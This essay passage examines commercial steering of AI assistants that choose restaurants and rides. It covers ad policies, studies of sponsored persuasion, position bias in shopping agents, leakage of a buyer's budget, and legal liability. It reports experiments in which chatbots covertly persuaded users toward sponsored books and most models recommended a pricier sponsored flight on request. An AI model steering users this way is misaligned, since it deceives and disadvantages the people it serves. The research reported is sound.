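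## Whose interests shape the choice, and who answers for it

An assistant that can book and pay without asking may also serve someone other than the rider. Steering means pushing a choice toward an option that benefits the platform or a seller instead of the user. A rider who asks for 2400 Mission Street can see that the address is wrong if the car stops at a restaurant that paid for the visit. But if the rider asks for the best Mexican food within 3 miles, the same stop looks like an ordinary judgement about food.

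A ride company could steer riders toward longer trips with a small change to the assistant. In the earlier example, taqueria C beat taqueria B when the assistant subtracted a tenth of a star for each mile. If the company halves that penalty, B wins by 4.425 to 4.385. B is 1.6 miles farther away, so at a fare of $2 a mile the company earns $3.20 more. A rider who asks why the car chose B will hear, truthfully, that B has a higher rating and more reviews. An honest designer might also have chosen the lower penalty, so no one can prove steering from that number alone.

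Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, measure commercial influence by comparing the assistant with and without the commercial intervention:

influence = P(x is chosen, with the intervention) − P(x is chosen, without it)

Here x is the promoted option, and the user and the situation stay the same. If an assistant picks B for 48 of 100 identical requests when B is paying and for 30 when it isn't, the influence is 18 percentage points. This comparison doesn't require deciding which taqueria is best. However, usually only the company that runs the assistant can switch off the payment and compare the results.

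The right remedy depends on where the influence comes from. Qiu and Mei propose disclosure for paid advertising, competition law for platforms that favour their own services, and better security against outsiders who plant text to sway an assistant without the platform's help.

### What companies sell as of late 2026

ChatGPT began showing ads in the United States in February 2026, and by August they also appeared in countries including Britain, Japan and Brazil. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads don't influence answers, that they are labeled and separate from the answer, and that advertisers can't see users' chats. In OpenAI's example, an ad for an enchilada kit follows advice about planning a potluck. Someone who asked for Mexican restaurants might see a restaurant's ad in the same position, but no restaurant is supposed to have paid to be named in the answer.

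Other companies set similar limits on ads. According to Qiu and Mei's review of official policies in May 2026, Microsoft puts Copilot's ads below the answer, Perplexity says advertisers can't pay to appear among its related products, and Anthropic says Claude will stay free of ads. Qiu and Mei found no company with a publicly documented auction for placing sponsored text inside an answer. These findings rely on the companies' own statements.

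Google has gone furthest toward mixing ads with recommendations. In *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026), it announced a test of "Highlighted Answers" in AI Mode, its conversational search. When AI Mode gives a list of recommendations, an ad labeled "Sponsored" can appear in the list itself. Google's example is a list of language apps, but a paid taqueria in a list of taquerias would work the same way.

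Google Maps has carried ads for longer. Google's *About ads in Maps* says they appear as square pins or beside a "Sponsored" label, including during navigation. Ads also appear in the short list of nearby businesses that Google shows for local searches. The share of these lists with ads rose from under 3% in early November 2025 to 22% by January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google Maps gains food ordering through Square and Toast* (2026).

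Google hasn't said whether restaurants can pay to be chosen by Ask Maps, the feature that puts a dish in the user's cart. When Ask Maps launched, executives declined to say whether businesses could eventually pay for placement, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Maps Launches AI Conversational Search With Ask Maps*. Google also didn't mention ads when it announced food ordering in August.

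Google is also preparing ads for its chatbot, though so far this is a hiring plan and not a product. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reported in December that Google DeepMind wanted to hire an engineering director to develop ads for the Gemini app. The listing describes using context from several messages to match people with ads. A rider who mentioned a birthday, then a budget, then a craving for mole would be easy to match with a restaurant.

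Uber sells advertising space on Uber Eats to restaurants and brands, and PPC Land reports that Uber added new ad formats in June 2026. Uber Eats is due to join Ask Maps, but Google hasn't said whether paid placement could affect which restaurants Ask Maps offers. Waymo may personalise any ads a rider sees, but there is no public sign that a restaurant can pay for the Gemini assistant in Waymo's cars to mention it.

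### Incentives that don't need an ad

An assistant can pass on a paid opinion even if its maker receives nothing. Many "best of" articles contain affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader buys. *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes an analysis of 106,758 citations in AI answers, in which 25.4% of the cited pages disclosed affiliate or paid ties. The person who did the analysis sells article placements and so has an interest in showing that they matter. A page that discloses a commission can still give good advice, but the assistant may drop the disclosure when it summarises the page.

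A platform may also favour its own services. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, an article on the work of Shahidi and colleagues, explains their distinction between a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends to its customers, and a "bring-your-own" agent, which the customer controls and takes between platforms. The borrowed agent is convenient and knows the platform well, but it may never show a competitor's product. For example, a delivery company's assistant might compare only the restaurants signed up with it. The rider would get a sensible pick from that list but wouldn't learn that the best taqueria nearby isn't on it.

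Platforms partly determine whether people can use their own agents. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, after allegations that the agent had accessed the site without permission. Amazon has a legitimate interest in controlling what software does on its site. But if platforms can exclude outside agents, customers may be left with the platform's own agent, and the platform has the strongest reason to build one that favours it.

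A ride company's interest in longer trips is still only a possible influence on where its assistant sends riders. Waymo's assistant can't change the destination, so it can't lengthen a trip by picking a farther restaurant. The incentive also varies. A longer trip brings in more money on a quiet afternoon, but on a busy Friday it keeps the car from picking up other riders, so the company might prefer a nearby taqueria.

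Drop-offs involve a smaller conflict of interest. Stopping on a wide side street may free the car two minutes sooner and leave the rider with a three-minute walk. The rider will notice the walk but can't easily tell whether the car stopped there for safety, because of traffic or to save the company time.

### How many people notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well a chatbot can steer a real choice. They had 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose one book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

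Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column gives the average share of their guesses that were right, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
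| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting a book first had little effect, and most of the change came from what the chatbot wrote about the book. The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, but that drop could be due to chance. So keeping ads separate from the answer, as OpenAI promises to do, probably protects users more than labelling ads that the assistant itself recommends.

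Participants weren't obviously worse off. Those in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered $1 instead. Once the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, a net 5% or so of participants in the three persuasion groups switched from the book to the dollar. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the rest. A restaurant that pays for recommendations because few diners come back could do more harm.

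Other users have missed ads in ordinary chatbot conversations. In *Ads that Talk Back*, by Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Among participants whose chatbot displayed a "sponsored" icon, about half said they hadn't noticed it.

Models will also steer users toward a worse deal if the company running them asks. In an earlier study, which *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) partly repeats, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that was about twice the price when gently instructed to favour it. The newer study tested ways for users to counter this. The most effective, a short addition to the user's prompt, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models.

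A rider could ask for a table showing the price, rating and distance of every taqueria in range, which would make it easier to spot a poor restaurant that had paid to be recommended. But the rider would then have to do the comparison themselves.

### What sways a shopping agent

Sellers can also try to influence an assistant directly. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to test what would work. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, and an AI agent had to choose one for a typical customer. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, such as staplers and toothpaste. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added tags such as "Sponsored" at random. Because the positions were shuffled, any consistent effect of position couldn't come from better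 products having better places.

From these choices they estimated how much each feature raised or lowered a product's chance of being chosen. The table shows how often, based on those estimates, each model would choose each position if all eight products were identical. Without bias, each position in the top row would get 12.5%, and the bottom row would get 50% in total.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
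|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first from left | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Whole bottom row | 23% | 26% | 41% |

The item in the top left corner gets three times an even share of GPT-4.1's choices but slightly less than an even share of Claude Sonnet 4's. Telling a model to ignore position didn't make much difference. Position still had a strong effect when the model received a plain list of data and no picture of the page. A platform could therefore steer an agent by changing the order of a list, even if every fact on the list is correct.

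All three models were more likely to choose products with lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews, though to different degrees. They were also more likely to choose a product the platform had tagged "Overall Pick" and less likely to choose one tagged "Sponsored". The labels that barely affected Salvi and colleagues' readers may therefore work better when software reads them for a person. But because endorsements attract agents, a platform also has a reason to endorse a product when it might once have sold an ad for it.

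The agents also made simple mistakes. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different product 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. The agents had no reason to pass over the higher rating in this test, though a gap that small between real taquerias may be chance. These models date from 2025, and newer releases generally made fewer such errors.

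Allouah and colleagues gave an AI system competitors' sales data and had it rewrite one product's description. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the AI model choosing what to buy. For a product that starts with an equal one-eighth share, that means 20% to 48% more sales without any change to the product.

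A rewrite may help the customer too. If a taqueria adds that it grinds its own corn, an assistant can match it with a rider who cares about masa, but the rider gains nothing if the taqueria adds only phrases that make models more likely to pick it. Sellers may also be able to pay to advertise to the agent, since some of the servers that supply AI agents with tools and data now serve ads. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines this practice.

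### How a request reveals what someone would pay

An assistant that shops for its user has to talk to sellers, and its questions can reveal how much the user would spend. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI buyer shop for headphones by chatting with an AI seller. Some buyers had a description of the customer, such as a consultant who flies often and wants something reliable, but no budget. Others had an exact budget and strict orders to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

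The estimates were much more accurate for the buyers with descriptions, even though those buyers had no number to reveal. Across customers whose true limits ranged from $50 to $500, each extra dollar a customer was willing to pay raised the estimate by an average of $1.00 for buyers with a description, but only $0.21 for buyers with a secret budget. The typical error was $48 with a description and $92 with a budget.

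The researchers deleted every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation, but this hardly helped. Each extra dollar still raised the estimate by $0.93, because the buyer's questions also revealed what the customer was like. For example, an agent shopping for a consultant asks about noise cancellation on long flights, while an agent shopping for a student hesitates over a $40 difference.

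The researchers wrote the descriptions to suggest particular budgets, and real customers may be harder to read. The experiment also measured only what a seller could infer, not whether it would charge more. A taqueria with printed prices can't easily charge one customer more than another, but it could suggest the tasting menu, and a delivery app could keep its discount for somebody who seems less willing to pay.

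"Under $30 a head" may therefore protect a diner in a second way, besides limiting how much the assistant can overspend, but only if the assistant keeps the limit private. If a signed payment mandate shows a restaurant a $60 limit, the restaurant knows the most it can charge. Alavi and Nozari suggest defences such as an intermediary that hides which customer an agent represents, though the agent then can't tailor its search as closely to that customer.

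### Fewer restaurants or more

Nobody has yet measured what happens to restaurants when a large share of diners let an assistant choose, and the closest evidence is mixed.

AI assistants could concentrate customers at a few businesses. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, some brands of stapler never sold, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time. In Pitenin's audit in Bali, most venues never appeared in any system's recommendations. If everyone within three miles used the same assistant with the same ranking, it would recommend the same taqueria first to all of them.

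But a taqueria, unlike an online seller of staplers, has a limited number of tables. If it seats 60 people and 1,000 riders ask for the best Mexican food on a Friday, an assistant that checks for free tables has to send most elsewhere. Crowding would then appear as long waits and higher prices at the favourite, and as a large gap between the places just above and just below the assistant's cut-off.

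Customers could also spread out across more restaurants, because comparing them would take less effort. A person might read about four taquerias before giving up, while an assistant can check forty and find a good one on a side street. LaMontagne predicts this as a general effect of easier search but doesn't measure it. Chen and colleagues' simulation provides some evidence for it, since heavy use of language models moved spending from chains to independent restaurants.

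Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the assistant's picks differ from one rider to another. An assistant that knows one rider wants table service and another wants a counter will divide them between B and C. The variety of assistants also matters, since GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose Claude's favoured watch only about a quarter of the time.

Updates to an assistant's model can also shift sales suddenly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row, and sales in the mock shop moved between products. A similar update could lose a taqueria a tenth of its customers, and the owner might spend weeks looking for a problem in the kitchen.

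### When the software's agreement binds its user

In the United States, people can be bound by a contract that their software made. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms. If a rider's assistant agrees to a $40 cancellation fee with a restaurant's booking system, the rider can't escape the fee just because a machine agreed to it.

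The word "agent" is misleading here. A human agent, such as an estate agent, owes the client duties that include loyalty. The Act's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, and a tool has no duties to anyone. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act more autonomously and left courts room to adapt.

Under the Act, someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel the result if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They have to report it promptly and must not have benefited from it. The rule clearly covers a person who types 22 instead of 2 on a booking page with no confirmation step. It fits less well if the person asked for two seats and their own assistant booked 22, because the Act refers to an error by the individual.

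Courts have little experience with software that makes open-ended choices. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld trades in which a program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew and intended when writing the program. That approach works if a person wrote the rule that set the price, but nobody wrote a rule telling a language model to prefer taqueria B, so a court might find no relevant intention.

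### Disclosure and loyalty

European Union law bans search results that hide paid advertising or payments for a higher ranking. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and in 2013 it told search engines to distinguish paid results clearly from the rest. It added that voice results need an audible disclosure. A car that reads out three taquerias should therefore disclose if one of them has paid for its placement. It is less clear how these rules apply to an assistant that sets off without presenting any results.

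Disclosure alone may not achieve much, since more than half of the readers in Salvi and colleagues' study picked a sponsored book despite the warning and labels. It also does nothing to stop a platform from quietly favouring its own services. The EU's Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms from doing this in their rankings, but only for services that the European Commission has designated.

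PPC Land reports that France's competition authority has also warned about who governs the protocols that shopping agents use, because businesses could become locked in to them. Google and its partners are developing such a protocol for food. If most restaurants could reach assistants only through it, Google would have influence over diners who had never opened Google Maps.

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue for a broader rule that companies entrusted with people's data shouldn't use it, or design their products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. This rule would bar an assistant from picking an option because the company earns more from it, even if the company disclosed the payment.

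In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen criticise a related proposal to treat online platforms somewhat like doctors or lawyers. They point out that the platforms' directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. They also find the proposed duties too vague to show what a company that depends on advertising for revenue would have to change.

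The vagueness makes a duty of loyalty hard to apply when a request contains the word "best". Three defensible rankings of the taquerias gave three different winners, so a court couldn't call an assistant disloyal simply for choosing the second of those winners. A strict duty might also leave people who can't pay with a weaker assistant or none. OpenAI uses ads to support free access, and free users can avoid them only by accepting fewer messages a day.

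A narrower duty would avoid much of this. The law could forbid companies from letting payments change which option an assistant picks, and require them to keep the records needed to check compliance. An auditor could then run the same thousand requests with and without the payments, as in Qiu and Mei's formula, and compare the picks. This wouldn't catch a company that set its distance penalty to encourage longer fares, because there would be no payment to remove. It would still cover the simplest and most tempting form of steering, and companies that already promise independent answers should find it fairly easy to accept.

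### Who pays for a mistake

A rider who asks for the "best" restaurant and gets a dull meal will almost certainly have to bear the loss, because "best" is an opinion. The rider has a stronger case if the assistant said something false. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An assistant that wrongly describes a kitchen as free of peanuts could expose its company to a much larger claim. An undisclosed payment from the restaurant might also make "best" deceptive, but that argument is largely untested for assistants.

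When a booking is wrong, the restaurant is usually in the strongest position, because it followed the booking it received. If the assistant books a table for two and pays a deposit when six people are coming, the rider probably owes the restaurant whatever the booking terms require, and would have to recover the money from the assistant's company, whose own terms may limit what it pays. But if the restaurant's system recorded six as two, the restaurant should bear the loss, provided that somebody kept a record of the exchange.

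Credit card rules may not protect the rider. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges at $50, but a charge isn't unauthorised if whoever made it had actual or apparent authority. A rider who connected a card to an assistant gave it some authority. It is unsettled whether that authority covers a $200 charge when the rider set a $60 limit.

If an unsafe drop-off injures a rider, the rider would normally claim against the robotaxi company for careless operation or a defective product. California also requires those who carry passengers for payment to use the "utmost care", although courts have had little chance to apply this standard to driverless cars. A passenger injured in a Tesla under supervised self-driving might sue the human driver first.

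If the assistant sent the car to a map pin beside a fast road, the robotaxi company might try to make the assistant's maker or the mapmaker pay part of the cost. But the driving system chose where to stop, and it should have refused an unsafe place whatever address it received. The assistant's maker is more exposed to liability if the assistant had information that the driving system lacked, such as that the rider uses a wheelchair, and didn't pass it on.
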